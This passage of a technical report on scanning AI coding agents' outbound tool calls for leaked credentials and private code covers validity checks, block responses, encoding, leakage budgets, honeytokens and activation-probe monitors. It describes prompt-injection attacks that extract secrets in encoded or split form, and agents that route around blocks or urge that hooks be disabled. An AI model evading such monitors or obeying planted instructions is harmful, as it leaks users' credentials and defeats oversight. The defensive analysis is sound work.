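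GitHub's *Validity checks* presents validity checking as a way to decide which exposed credentials to deal with first. GitGuardian now also uses it to decide what to block. Until November 2026, its hooks stopped an agent for any secret they found, including revoked keys. On 20 November, GitGuardian announced in *Invalid secrets no longer block your developers and AI coding agents* (2026) that secrets confirmed as invalid would no longer cause a block. On the company's own developer machines, the change removed about one in eight blocks.

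GitGuardian's *Validity checks* gives five possible results, only one of which lets the secret through:

| Result | Meaning | Does it block? |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The credential works | Yes |
| Invalid | The provider has rejected it | No |
| Failed to check | The provider was unavailable, or its answer was unclear | Yes |
| Cannot check | No check exists for this type, or checks are off | Yes |
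| Unknown | GitGuardian has not checked it yet | Yes |

GitGuardian's reason is that after a block, the agent can't replace a dead key or remove it from the developer's environment, so the agent suggests disabling the hook or ignoring the secret. A developer who gets this advice several times a day may follow it, and then nothing checks the calls that contain live keys. GitGuardian sells the hooks and offers no figures on how often developers switch them off, but the argument is plausible. It is also consistent with the warning about alert fatigue in the 2023 study by Basak and colleagues.

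The "one in eight" figure is not an error rate, because the other seven blocks include live credentials, passwords that GitGuardian could not check and probably some harmless strings. In the hypothetical example, cutting false alarms by one-eighth would leave 105 for one real leak, so only 0.9% of alarms would be correct.

The validity check is of limited use for generic secrets. If a scanner finds a random-looking value under the name `token`, it can't determine which service to check it against, as GitGuardian points out. The database password in the bug report can't be checked either, unless the scanner can identify and reach the server. The scanner's own rules are also least reliable for these credentials, so the validity check is unavailable where it would help most.

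A check can also be wrong because it queries the wrong server. By default, GitGuardian tests GitLab tokens against gitlab.com. A company that runs its own GitLab server has to add that server's address, which requires the most expensive plan. Otherwise gitlab.com may reject a token that works on the company's server, and the scanner could drop the token as invalid. Dropped secrets don't appear anywhere in the scan result, so nobody reading it would notice the mistake. Companies with their own servers should test the filter with a harmless live token before relying on it.

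A validity check has drawbacks even when it works. A scanner that only compares text could discard a string after matching it, but a validity check has to send the complete, usable credential over the network. If the vendor runs the check on its own servers, it holds a working key, at least briefly. The provider's logs then show a use of the key that its owner didn't make. Some companies plant honeytokens, fake credentials that raise an alert when anyone uses them, and a validity check by another vendor's scanner could set one off. The check also delays the call and fails when the provider is unreachable.

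Local tests, such as verifying the checksums in GitHub's tokens, can remove some false alarms without these drawbacks. Datadog also uses local tests for some types of secret. GitGuardian lets users exclude a noisy detector or certain file paths, and ignore secrets that are already on the company's dashboard. Ignoring known secrets suits a developer cleaning up old code, but on an outbound call it could let a working key go to a new recipient.

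### What to do with a flagged call

Once the check has flagged a call, it can deny the call, ask a person, redact the credential, or apply a rule that allows each credential only to its own provider. The table shows how these would work on three invented calls:

| Call | Deny | Ask a person | Redact and continue | Allow only to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report with a live AWS key in its text | Stops the leak; the agent has to file the report again | Stops the leak if the person refuses | Files the report without the key | Stops the leak |
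| Payment request with the payment service's key in a header | Breaks the request | Delays the request | Breaks the request, because the service rejects the placeholder | Lets the request through |
| Search for a commit ID that the scanner mistakes for a key | Blocks a harmless search | Delays a harmless search | Searches for a placeholder and finds nothing useful | Blocks the search, because the "key" has no provider |

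**Denial** is the safest response when the call doesn't need the credential, and the agent can usually fix a bug report or a search query without help. But denial also breaks calls that can't work without the credential, and calls that need a harmless string the scanner has mistaken for one, such as the commit ID in a commit lookup. After repeated denials, the agent may give up or try to do the same job through a tool that the check doesn't cover.

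**Asking a person** makes sense when the answer depends on something that isn't in the call, such as whether a key belongs to a test account. It doesn't work for unattended agents, such as those running overnight. It also works badly at scale. At the rates in the hypothetical example, 100 agents that each make 200 outbound calls a day would raise about 240 false alarms and two real ones daily. A person who has approved the last hundred requests is likely to approve the next one without reading it.

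Before Li and colleagues added the blocking hook at Uber, a separate system sent suspicious agent sessions to security staff after the event. There were soon more alerts about credentials than the staff could review, and the credential had often left the company by the time an alert appeared. Across all types of alert, the reviewers judged 49% to be false. Many of the false alerts came from long, complicated sessions, such as an agent analysing a large codebase. A company that wants people to decide should therefore send them only the few cases that the scanner can't settle.

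**Redaction** suits text written for a reader, such as a log extract or a bug description. The text is still useful without the key, and the agent doesn't lose a turn. Redaction fails when the receiving program needs the exact value. A server will refuse a login that contains a placeholder, and a signed request will no longer match its signature. The agent then receives an error such as "invalid key" and may spend an hour investigating a credential that didn't cause the problem. The check should therefore tell the agent about every replacement.

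False positives are also harder to notice with redaction than with denial. If the scanner replaces a commit ID in a bug report, the call succeeds and the developers who read the report lose a detail they need. Redaction can also miss part of a secret. If a scanner redacts only part of a password, the rest still goes out. De Bourcy and colleagues found that Privacy Filter often detects a secret but misjudges where it begins or ends, and its combined score for exact matches on CredData was 0.62. A careful system would remove the whole field or deny the call when the boundaries are uncertain.

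**Destination rules** let an agent send a correctly detected, working credential to its provider without a person's approval. They need a list that links each credential to its provider's domain. The model can't be relied on to check a request's destination against that list. *CredLeakBench* (2026), a test of whether agents hand credentials to the wrong site, found that agents rarely verify the destination unless prompted. In one setting, giving GPT-5-mini the official domain and telling it to compare against it cut leaks from 71.9% to 22.4%. That is a large improvement, but an exact comparison in ordinary code would fail less often.

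The agents in *CredLeakBench* also tended to look only at the hostname. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked credentials in 9.4% of cases with a misspelled domain, but in 90.6% of cases where the domain was correct but the connection was unencrypted. A destination rule therefore has to require both HTTPS and the exact domain, and has to apply again if the site redirects the request.

The rule also has to name the permitted field, as Pipelock's core rules do. A GitHub token belongs in the header that logs the agent in to GitHub, but not in the text of a public issue, even though both go to GitHub. The rule should cover one specific key rather than every key of that type, because an agent using a key from someone else's account could send the company's data to that account.

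Destination rules block legitimate requests when the list is incomplete. A provider may open a new regional address, or a company may route its requests through an internal gateway. Some services also need another company's credential; for example, a deployment platform may require a cloud key to publish the application. Database passwords and private keys have no public provider, so an administrator has to enter their destinations by hand.

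The four responses work best in combination. The check can first let through known credentials that are going to the right place in the right field. It can then redact clear matches in free text and deny other clear matches. Doubtful cases can go to a person during working hours, and the company has to decide in advance what happens to them at night. Denial is the safer default for an agent with access to production systems.

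### What the block message should tell the agent

After a denial, the model's next step depends largely on the message it receives. "Request failed" is a poor message because the model may treat it as a network fault and send the same call again. GitGuardian's hooks name the detected secret and explain what to remove, so the agent can correct the call and retry.

A good message for the earlier bug report might read:

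```
Blocked: this call contains credentials.
Fields:  details.settings.AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID
         details.settings.AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY
         details.settings.DB_PASSWORD
Action:  remove these values and send the report again.
         If the task needs them, stop and ask the developer.
```

The message lists all three fields at once. If it named only the first, the agent would need three attempts to file one report. The last line gives the agent an alternative. Without it, an agent instructed to finish the task might try to work around the block or recommend turning off the check.

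An agent following a planted instruction receives the same message, so every detail that helps an honest repair also shows a misdirected agent what the check looks for. Even a bare refusal reveals that something in the call matched. Naming the fields adds little, because the model wrote the call and already has its contents. But the text of the pattern, the entropy threshold and the numerical score reveal the scanner's limits, and an agent doesn't need them to delete a password. They belong in a log for the security team that the agent can't read.

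ggshield hides secrets in its messages by default but has an option to show them in plain text, which administrators should leave off for hooks.

False positives make the block message harder to word. If the scanner has mistaken a commit ID for a key, "remove this value" is bad advice, and the agent can't prove that the string is harmless. The message can give the suspected type ("possible API key") and tell the agent to check with the developer if the value may be something else. As with push bypasses, the agent should not control any exceptions.

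Limiting the number of attempts makes a detailed block message less risky. An agent fixing a blocked bug report normally succeeds on the second try. If the check blocks several calls in a row to the same destination, it can stop giving details, hold further calls to that destination and alert a person. This will sometimes interrupt an agent that is only confused, but a person should also look at a confused agent that keeps trying to send a credential.

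## How far can a scanner deal with encoded or fragmented secrets?

A coding agent that reports a failed deployment may paste in a secrets file from Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of machines. Kubernetes writes the values in these files in Base64, which represents any data with 64 common characters. AWS's dummy key ID looks like this before and after encoding:

```
as issued    AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE
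in Base64    QUtJQUlPU0ZPRE5ON0VYQU1QTEU=
```

The earlier pattern rule for the prefix AKIA matches the first line but not the second, because encoding changes the format that the rule describes. The second line still contains the whole key ID, and anyone can decode it. Splitting a key can also prevent a match. If a log prints half of a key in one field and half in another, neither half is long enough to match.

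Encoded secrets often leak by accident. Josefsson (2006), in *Base-N Encodings*, the specification for Base64 and related formats, warns that encoding makes a password harder to recognise but doesn't protect it. People have unknowingly revealed passwords by posting records of network exchanges to illustrate some other problem. Leon, in *Secret Scanning Encoded and Archived Data*, describes a search of GitHub for QUtJQ, the start of an encoded AWS key ID. The search returned more than 4,000 results, and although most of the keys were invalid, many were live.

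Decoding helps even when nobody is trying to hide a secret. It helps less against prompt injection, because the scanner must already support each form the secret could take.

### Decoding before matching

A scanner can look for text that seems encoded, decode it and run its usual rules on the result. The open-source scanner Gitleaks handles percent-encoding, hexadecimal strings of at least 32 characters and Base64 strings of at least 16, according to its *README.md*. It accepts a decoded value only if it consists of printable ASCII, the ordinary letters, digits and symbols on an English keyboard. A random 16-character Base64 string has about a one in 147,000 chance of meeting that condition, so the scanner wastes little time on random IDs. An eight-character password takes up only 12 characters in Base64, so Gitleaks would not decode it. In version 8.26, Gitleaks does no decoding until the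 user sets a maximum depth.

The depth setting exists because decoded text can contain more encoded text. A simple scanner would apply each of its d decoders to the original string, then apply them all again to each result. At depth k it could have dᵏ new strings to scan. With four decoders, the numbers grow like this:

| Depth | New strings at this depth | Total, including the original |
|---|---|---|
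| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 16 | 21 |
| 3 | 64 | 85 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,365 |

These are upper limits, since most strings aren't valid in most encodings. Gitleaks avoids the growth by replacing each encoded segment with its decoded value in place (in *decoder.go*), so each pass produces one new text, however many encodings it finds. It repeats this until nothing is left to decode. Five layers therefore take about five passes instead of a thousand scans, and the Gitleaks project says decoding barely increases scan times.

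The drawback is that the decoder reads each segment in only one format. A string of hexadecimal digits can also be valid Base64, and if the decoder uses the wrong format, the credential stays hidden. According to a comment in its *base64.go*, Gitleaks also saves time by skipping strings without certain characters that Base64 text usually contains. This avoids decoding long names in source code but risks missing about 1% of Base64 data.

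Decoding also needs size limits, because a small compressed file can expand to many times its size. The scanner pleno-dlp opens nested archives up to four levels deep by default, and stops at 50 MiB for one file and 200 MiB in total. An outbound check has to treat anything beyond such a limit as suspicious, as AEGIS does with deeply nested arguments.

Scanners differ in which formats they can decode. Leon, whose company makes TruffleHog, says it decodes Base64, UTF-16 (a text format common on Windows) and escaped Unicode, and opens a couple of dozen compressed formats. AppSecSanta, a software review site, says Betterleaks handles Base64, hexadecimal, percent-encoding and Unicode.

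In February 2025, GitHub (2025) announced Base64 detection, starting with four kinds of its own tokens. In October it added 21 types, mostly from other companies, which push protection blocks by default (GitHub, *Secret scanning detects Base64-encoded secrets and more*, 2025). The additions closed a gap that Leon had pointed out for encoded AWS keys. Still, 21 is a small part of the 532 provider patterns GitHub now lists, so a buyer should ask which Base64-encoded credentials a product can find, not just whether it decodes Base64.

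Generic secrets are harder to detect when encoded. GitGuardian's *Base64 Generic high entropy secret* detector looks for a suspicious name and its value inside the decoded text, and finds about 70 cases per million commits. It can't detect the secret if someone encoded the value without the name.

### Comparing with encoded copies of known secrets

A scanner with a list of the company's secrets can encode each one in several ways and search for the encoded versions along with the original, instead of decoding the traffic.

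Base64 complicates the preparation. It converts three bytes at a time into four characters, so the encoded form of a secret depends on how many bytes come before it. The letters AKIA have three possible forms:

| Bytes before AKIA | Encoded characters that don't depend on the surrounding text |
|---|---|
| 0, 3, 6 and so on | QUtJQ |
| 1, 4, 7 and so on | FLSU |
| 2, 5, 8 and so on | BS0lB |

Leon's search for QUtJQ covered only the first row, so it probably missed many encoded keys. A scanner needs to search for all three Base64 forms of every secret, leaving out the characters at each end that depend on neighbouring text. For 50 secrets, the plain value, three Base64 forms and two hexadecimal forms (upper and lower case) make 300 strings. Covering a second layer of encoding would multiply that number again.

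GitHub's automated workflows have removed secrets from their logs by searching for exact copies of each secret and for common encodings such as Base64, according to an older version of GitHub's security guide. The current guide still warns that redaction isn't guaranteed, because a program can transform a value in many ways.

Some of those transformations are routine. CloudBees' *Mask ephemeral secrets in Pipeline build logs* explains that a shell may add escape characters when it prints a password containing quotation marks or dollar signs, so the printed version no longer matches the stored one. CloudBees' build software also doesn't mask secrets inside Base64 output. Both companies are describing logs, but a scanner that compares tool arguments with known secrets has the same problem.

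### Joining the fields of one call

A credential can also be split across several parts of one tool call. Private keys usually span many lines, and a tool that accepts a list of log lines may receive each line of a key as a separate string. The scanner can join neighbouring strings in order and run its rules again on the result.

Joining strings in other orders quickly becomes impractical. A call with n strings has n − 1 neighbouring pairs but n(n − 1) ordered pairs. At AEGIS's limit of 10,000 strings, that is nearly 100 million ordered pairs, and secrets split into three or more parts would add more combinations. Joining strings in their original order takes little computation and handles accidental splits, but it misses secrets whose parts are arranged differently.

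Joining fields, like joining lines, can produce false matches, so a match that crosses a join is weaker evidence than a match inside one field, unless the joined value is on the list of known secrets or passes a checksum test. The scanner should also keep the results for each original field so that it redacts the right text.

### Keeping state across calls

If the parts of a credential leave in separate calls, a scanner that keeps no record of earlier calls can't connect them. Waldrep explains in *One request looks clean. Five requests leak your AWS key* that Pipelock keeps a record for each session. It adds the text from every outbound request to a buffer and runs the credential rules on the combined text before it forwards the next request. Parameter names go in a separate buffer from values. Web fetches, WebSocket messages and MCP calls all count towards the same session, so changing tools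 doesn't start a new record.

By default, the buffer holds 64 KB of text per session for five minutes and drops the oldest text when it is full. A thousand sessions would need only about 64 MB, so memory use isn't the main drawback. The buffer needs protection because it holds everything the agents have recently sent, which may include secrets. A longer window would connect calls that are further apart, but it would also combine more unrelated text and produce more false matches. Pipelock turns the feature on only in its two strictest presets, so other users can test it on their own traffic before enabling it.

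Waldrep acknowledges that the buffer doesn't reliably catch parts of a secret that are themselves encoded, that leave further apart than the window, or that leave in different sessions. The proxy identifies a session by the agent's name and the machine's network address, so it keeps a separate record for traffic from a second address. Linking sessions would help, but Waldrep notes that it raises privacy and scaling problems.

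Pipelock blocks the request that completes the match, but that request may contain only a very small part of the credential. The earlier requests have already reached their destination, so the company still has to replace the credential.

### Content encrypted under an unknown key

Anyone can reverse Base64, but reversing encryption requires a key. Without the key, an encrypted password and an encrypted backup both look like random data. In *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP* (2008), Borders and Prakash said that data loss prevention (DLP) systems are fundamentally unable to identify encrypted leaks, and that searching for sensitive data is impossible in the general case. Adding pattern rules or a trained classifier doesn't solve this, because both need readable content.

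Pipelock's developer, writing as LPW in *What is an agent firewall?*, makes the same concession about encrypted content and new credential formats. He argues that scanning still covers the common case because most real leaks involve well-known key formats. The article gives no figures for this claim, which is more plausible for accidental leaks than for deliberate ones.

The check can still use the size, destination or origin of content it can't read. Size can reveal the upload of an entire encrypted project, but a single credential fits into almost any field. A destination rule can allow encrypted backups to the company's own storage and block unreadable data everywhere else, but it will also block some legitimate requests that contain compressed attachments or signed tokens. Using origin requires knowing whether a value came from a sensitive file, which takes provenance tracking rather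 than a better scanner.

### How much does a partial leak give away?

When only part of a secret leaks, the damage depends on how many possibilities remain for someone trying to guess the rest. A secret chosen at random from N equally likely values holds log₂ N bits, and each bit that leaks halves the number of values left. A scanner's entropy score, by contrast, measures only how varied the characters in one string are.

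A GitHub token contains 30 random characters from an alphabet of 62:

```
30 × log2(62) = 30 × 5.954 = 178.6 bits
```

GitHub rounds the token's entropy down to 178 bits. The checksum at the end adds no entropy, so a token that leaks without it is still fully exposed. A scanner that compares calls with known secrets should therefore flag long portions of a token as well as complete copies.

Suppose that 10 bits leak, which is less than two characters' worth. The number of possible values falls by a factor of 1,024:

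| Credential | Bits before | Bits after | Possible values left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 random characters from 62 | 178.6 | 168.6 | About 6 × 10⁵⁰ |
| 8 random lower-case letters | 37.6 | 27.6 | About 204 million |
| One of a million common passwords, equally likely | 19.9 | 9.9 | About 977 |

At a trillion guesses a second, finding the random token would still take around 10³¹ years on average. Someone with a stolen password database could test 204 million candidates almost instantly, and even a login page that permits only a few guesses a minute may not protect a password with 977 candidates left. A partial leak can therefore make a short password easy to guess, and short passwords are also the hardest credentials to recognise with pattern rules and decoders.

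Repeated small leaks can use up the safety margin that a long token provides. At 10 bits a call, 18 calls would carry more bits than the whole token contains. A limit on each call therefore can't protect the token without a running total across calls.

### Leakage budgets

A leakage budget keeps a running total of outgoing data and warns or blocks when the total reaches a limit. Pipelock's adds up the entropy of outgoing text. Its default limit is 4,096 bits in five minutes, which Waldrep puts at about 500 characters of random data. Around 20 GitHub tokens fit within that limit, so the budget can catch a bulk transfer but not the leak of a single key.

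Lowering the limit would soon interfere with normal work. At 3.98 bits per character, the harmless query "payment error 401 invalid key" comes to about 115 bits. If the budget counts text this way, 36 such queries in five minutes would exceed it. Waldrep describes the measure as a medium-confidence signal because code, signed tokens and random IDs also use up the budget. According to the article, going over the limit only causes a warning by default, but its sample configuration sets the action to "block", so administrators should check their settings.

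Borders and Prakash made the count more accurate. Much of a web request follows from earlier traffic or the protocol's rules, so it can't contain new information from the sender. Their method predicts each request and counts only the difference from the prediction. A header that the browser repeats every time counts once. An image that a page loads automatically normally adds nothing, while a click on one of n links adds log₂ n bits, or 6 bits for a page with 64 links. Text that a user types into a form counts as new, apart from any default text already there.

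The measurements covered six 30-minute browsing sessions. The byte count fell from 108,565 to 351 for blog reading and from 619,661 to 37,218 for web mail. Much of the remaining web-mail count came from scripts that created addresses the method couldn't predict. The measurements are old, and modern pages depend far more on scripts.

The result is an upper limit on what the content of the requests could have leaked, whatever the encoding, but it leaves out information in their timing. Even 351 bytes is 2,808 bits, enough for 15 random tokens. The method also suits browsing better than most tool calls. An agent that follows a link from a page makes a predictable request, whereas a search query or bug report is mostly new text. Borders and Prakash excluded email because nearly all the information is in a body that the sender can write freely.

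### Honeytokens

A honeytoken, the fake credential mentioned earlier, doesn't depend on recognising data in transit. Since August 2026, GitGuardian has offered to plant a decoy AWS key on developers' machines, in the file where credential-stealing programs look first. In November it added a Kubernetes decoy that points to a cluster GitGuardian controls. Any request with the decoy triggers an alert that includes the network address of the request and the name of the machine where the file was planted.

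A honeytoken is a decoy key that triggers an alert when someone tries to use it. Encoding or encrypting it on the way out doesn't prevent the alert, because a thief has to restore the key to its working form before using it. But the alert comes only after the leak, and there is no alert if an agent leaks a real key instead, such as by pasting it into a public bug report. The alert also identifies the machine but not the tool call, so investigators still need the agent's logs.

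GitGuardian argues that any use of a decoy is unauthorised because it has no legitimate purpose. Coding agents weaken that argument somewhat, because an agent that needs access to a cluster might find the decoy and try it in good faith. GitGuardian reduces the risk by never making the decoy the active cluster on a machine that already has a Kubernetes configuration, but an agent can still read the other entries in the file. If the decoys are also on the outbound scanner's list of known secrets, a match would reveal, before a real credential leaves, that the agent is copying credentials into its calls.

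### *Caught in the Act(ivation)*: three monitors for credential leaks

In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) describe a research prototype that combines three methods: honeytokens, a probe that reads the model's internal state before any text appears, and a leakage score that accumulates over a conversation. They assume an attacker can plant instructions in the model's context and may know that the monitors exist, but doesn't know their thresholds or which credentials are fake.

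**The activation probe** uses the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. These exist before the model writes an answer, so a later change of encoding can't alter them. Chauhan and Revankar read the activations at the end of the prompt, where the model can draw on both the credential and any malicious instruction. In these models, each position can draw only on the text before it, so the activations at a password near the start of the context aren't affected by a malicious instruction further down.

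They take the last quarter of the model's layers and average the activations at those final positions. For each layer, they then calculate the distance from the average for 500 harmless prompts:

distance = √ Σ (zᵢ − μᵢ)² / (σᵢ² + 0.001)

Here zᵢ is one of the activations, μᵢ is its usual value and σᵢ² is its usual variance, so a deviation counts for more in an activation that normally varies little. A small neural network, with 9,473 parameters when it covers eight layers, combines the distances into a decision.

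On held-out prompts for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe had an F1 score of 0.990 and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts. The best text-based detector, which compares meanings, scored 0.79 and wrongly flagged 9%. The probe also stayed accurate on a separate set of attacks, not used in training, that asked for credentials in encoded, reworded or split form.

The result is promising, but the test conditions were favourable. The researchers knew where the credentials were, and they warn that scores this high need careful checks for overlap between training and test data. Nobody has tested whether a probe trained on one model works on another. The attack prompts also asked for credentials, so the result may not apply to an agent that accidentally copies one during legitimate work. A company using a closed model can't run the probe because only the provider has access to the activations.

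The researchers generate the honeytokens from a model of which character tends to follow which in real credentials of each format. They add random noise to the model's counts to limit how much any one real credential can influence the decoys. They set the alarm threshold from the scores of harmless outputs, a method called conformal calibration, so nobody has to tune it by hand. The threshold is reliable only if future harmless text resembles the calibration text.

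An attacker who takes a decoy triggers the alarm, so the chance of detection depends on the numbers of real and fake credentials:

P(detection) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

If an attacker picks one credential at random from k decoys and m real ones, the chance that they pick a decoy and the scanner detects it is (1 − β)k/(k + m), where β is the chance of missing a leaked decoy. With eight decoys, two real keys and a 1% miss rate, this is 79%. In a coding project, however, the source code often names the variable that the program uses, which could identify the real key and make the decoys useless.

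The detector found 99% of leaked decoys in a small set of scenarios. On a broader collection of single-turn attacks, the text search for decoys detected only 30%. The other results on that collection show how much the prototype relies on the probe:

| System | Attacks detected | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Search for decoys in the output | 30% | 0% |
| Output sanitizer | 55% | 8% |
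| Input filter | 60% | 15% |
| Prototype without the activation probe | 71% | 0.8% |
| Activation probe alone | 88% | 1.5% |
| Full prototype | 94% | 1.8% |

**The cumulative score** estimates how much each reply reveals about the secrets in the context. A small trained model, the critic, receives the reply, the real secret context and 16 false ones. If the reply helps the critic pick out the real context, it has revealed something:

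score = log₂ 17 + log₂ p

The value p is the probability the critic assigns to the real context. If the critic has no useful information, p is 1/17 and the score is 0. At p = 1/2 the score is 3.09 bits, and at p = 1 it reaches its maximum of 4.09 bits. The monitor adds up the scores, removes suspicious text when the total reaches 90% of the budget, and blocks the reply at 100%.

Chauhan and Revankar tested a budget of 10 bits on 50 synthetic conversations. Each had 20 turns, of which between four and eight tried to extract a little of a secret:

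| Method | Conversations detected | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Substring matching | 0% | 0% |
| Honeytoken baseline | 6% | 0% |
| LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, on each turn | 12% | 4% |
| Cumulative score | 90% | 0% |

The cumulative score triggered at turn 9 on average. The comparison supports keeping a running total, since the other methods couldn't connect one turn with the next. But the 90% figure represents 45 of 50 conversations, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 79% to 96%. The researchers also wrote the conversations. Every conversation included attack turns, so the lack of false blocks doesn't show how the monitor would behave over weeks of ordinary sessions.

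The attacks it missed came early in conversations that ended before the total reached the threshold. Starting a new session also resets the total unless the system stores it. One turn can add at most 4.09 bits, even if the reply contains an entire 179-bit token, so the budget takes at least three turns to fill. The prototype therefore relies on the other two monitors for large leaks.

In theory, the score is also only a lower bound on the information revealed, so the real amount can be higher. A reading of 10 bits therefore doesn't prove that 169 bits of a random token remain unknown. Chauhan and Revankar call the score a practical signal and say that a formal guarantee would need a more conservative estimate or a separate system for tracking information.

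The tests don't cover credentials in structured tool-call arguments, which is the largest gap for coding agents. The prototype monitors the model's replies, but a coding agent can also send a key to an outside service in a JSON field. Chauhan and Revankar call this a severe blind spot and recommend applying the honeytoken and leakage checks to arguments before each call goes out, though their detection rates can't be used to predict how well that would work.

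In tool calls, authorised credentials would also use up the budget. A critic that detects the payment service's key in a payment request could add as much as 4.09 bits each time, so three ordinary payments could exhaust a 10-bit budget without any leak. The monitor would therefore also need rules for where each credential may be sent.

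## Can the check recognise private source code?

A bug report can leak private source code as easily as a password. In this invented call, an agent pastes part of a company's pricing program into a public issue tracker:

```json
{"tool": "create_issue",
 "arguments": {
   "title": "Retry loop never ends",
   "body": "for attempt in range(limit):\n  quote = fetch_rate(carrier, parcel)\n  if quote.total < floor: break"}}
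```

No credential rule would match these lines, which have no prefix, checksum or suspicious field name. GitHub warns that its tool-call scanning doesn't stop leaks of non-secret data.

Private code uses the same languages, libraries and habits as public code. In *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code*, Gabel and Su tested how much of 6,000 software projects they could assemble from pieces of a 420-million-line collection, and found that surprisingly large fragments recur. A classifier can learn to tell code from English, but nothing in the loop above shows whether it came from a company's product or a tutorial. The scanner therefore needs some information about the company's own code.

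Blocking all code isn't practical either, because agents have to send some of it to do their work. A bug report without the failing lines may be useless, and an agent that pushes changes to the company's own repository has to send the code itself. Still, developers worry about where their code goes. *Impossible to hide secret* (2026), a study of problems reported with AI code editors, counted 194 posts about privacy, including one asking how others deal with proprietary code possibly being sent to third parties. These posts don't show how often code leaks.

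A company can give the scanner knowledge of its code through fingerprints, marker strings or lists of names, or it can simply limit how much text leaves:

| Method | If someone renames things | If someone paraphrases the code | If the excerpt is short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | Often still match | Usually miss | Miss below a minimum length |
| Marker strings | Still match if the marker remains | Miss | Match only if the excerpt includes a marker |
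| Lists of internal names | Miss the changed names | Usually miss | Can match a single name |
| Size limits | No effect | Little effect | Let the excerpt through |

### Fingerprints and winnowing

A hash is a number calculated from a piece of text. The hash of a whole file identifies only exact copies, so fingerprinting divides the file into short overlapping fragments and hashes each one. Storing every hash would take more space than the code itself, so the scanner keeps only some of them.

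Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken introduced a reliable way to choose them in *Winnowing* (2003). Their small example uses the text "A do run run run, a do run run", fragments of five characters and made-up hash values:

1. Remove spaces, punctuation and capitals.
2. Take every run of five characters and hash it.
3. Move a window of four hashes along the list, one step at a time.
4. Keep the smallest hash in each window, or the rightmost one if there is a tie.

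```
text        adorunrunrunadorunrun
fragments   adoru dorun orunr runru unrun nrunr runru unrun nruna ...
hashes      77    74    42    17    98    50    17    98    8     ...
windows     (77 74 42 17)  (74 42 17 98)  (42 17 98 50)  ...
kept        17  17  8  39  17
```

Neighbouring windows often have the same smallest hash, so the 17 hashes reduce to five fingerprints. If an outgoing call contains "run run, a do", its five fragments have the hashes 17, 98, 8, 88 and 67. The smallest hash in each of the two windows of four is 8, which is among the stored fingerprints, so the scanner finds the copy.

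With fragments of k characters and windows of w hashes, winnowing always detects a shared passage of at least w + k − 1 characters (eight in this example) and never detects one shorter than k. Between those lengths, detection depends on which hashes are smallest.

In a test on 500,000 web pages, Schleimer and colleagues used fragments of 50 characters and windows of 100 hashes. Winnowing kept 38.5 million of 1.94 billion hashes, or about 2%. Those settings guarantee a match for any shared passage of 149 characters, which is a few lines of code. But they can't match anything under 50 characters, such as a function name or the earlier query "payment error 401 invalid key".

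### What weakens a fingerprint

With shorter fragments, the check can catch shorter excerpts, but short excerpts are also harder to trace. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, while looking for ways to trace AI-written code to its training data. They used winnowing to search 100,000 pieces of code for each excerpt's source, after renaming some words in half of the excerpts. The score would be 100 if the correct source always ranked first, and 50 if it always ranked second.

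| Excerpt length in tokens | Average lines of code | Winnowing score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.5 | 20.4 |
| 15 | 2.2 | 46.0 |
| 30 | 3.7 | 68.3 |
| 60 | 6.5 | 84.2 |
| 480 | 30.6 | 97.8 |

An outbound check's task is somewhat easier, since it only has to decide whether an excerpt comes from any private file. But it also has to avoid flagging public code, which this test didn't measure.

**Renaming** lowered the average score only slightly, from 66.1 to 61.6, when Gurioli and colleagues raised the chance of replacing each eligible word from 10% to 60%. Only words of more than three letters that occurred more than twice in an excerpt were eligible, so many names stayed the same. Winnowing can still match renamed code because it compares sets of small fragments. A tool that looked for long unbroken matches scored only 44.3 on renamed excerpts of 60 tokens.

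The scanner can also replace every variable name with the same letter before hashing, so `total = price * rate` becomes `V=V*V`. But `V=V*V` also matches many lines in other programs, so masking names works better on long excerpts. Dolos, a tool that helps teachers find copied assignments, parses each program and masks it before winnowing. According to *Discovering and exploring cases of educational source code plagiarism with Dolos* (2024), reordering blocks of code doesn't affect its comparison either. But Dolos works on source files, and a tool call may contain half a function inside an English sentence, which is harder to parse.

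Paraphrasing makes code even harder to recognise. If the model rewrites a function with different statements, few fragments remain the same, and if it explains the algorithm in English, there may be none. Gurioli and colleagues excluded substantially rewritten code from their test because such code may resemble many sources.

Shapira, Shapira and Shabtai (2013), in *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting*, proposed a way to fingerprint ordinary documents so that a changed word or a new word order doesn't break every match. The method takes groups of words, which can skip over words in between, and sorts the words in each group alphabetically. With groups of three words and up to two skips, it produces about six times as many groups as taking only adjacent words. It suits code less well, because sorting removes the difference between `a - b` and `b - a`.

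**Shared material** causes false alarms. A private project may contain licence text, generated settings and functions copied from open-source packages. Shapira and colleagues give the example of a confidential email and an invitation to play poker that match because they have the same signature block. Their method discards any word group that appears in too many non-confidential documents. A company could similarly discard fingerprints that occur in the open-source packages it uses.

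Discarding too many common fragments makes the scanner miss real copies. Gurioli and colleagues also built a search system that selects candidates with a trained model and ranks them with winnowing. It scored 71.8 when it ignored fragments found in more than 0.5% of files, but only 32.5 when the threshold was 0.1%.

### Marker strings

A company can place a distinctive string in its private files and have the scanner search for it:

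```python
# EXAMPLECO-PRIVATE-7F3C
```

Searching for a random marker in a source file's comments is as simple as applying a credential rule with a fixed prefix, and should cause almost no false alarms. The search works best when an agent attaches a whole file. Renaming every variable in the file doesn't affect the search, because the marker is in a comment.

Short excerpts usually leave the marker out. If a file has a marker every 50 lines, a random six-line excerpt contains one only 12% of the time. More frequent markers would raise that figure but clutter the code. A model may also drop comments, including markers, when it copies a function. The clean-up step before fingerprinting may remove them too, so the scanner has to look for markers in the original text first.

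Some document systems attach the label to the file rather than to its text. Shapira and colleagues note that such a label can remain when another program compresses the file. But a tool call often contains text the model has copied out of a file, and the file's label isn't copied with it.

Markers also appear in legitimate calls, such as a push to the company's own repository. So the scanner must allow marked code to go to approved destinations, just as it allows a payment key to go to the payment service.

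### Lists of internal names

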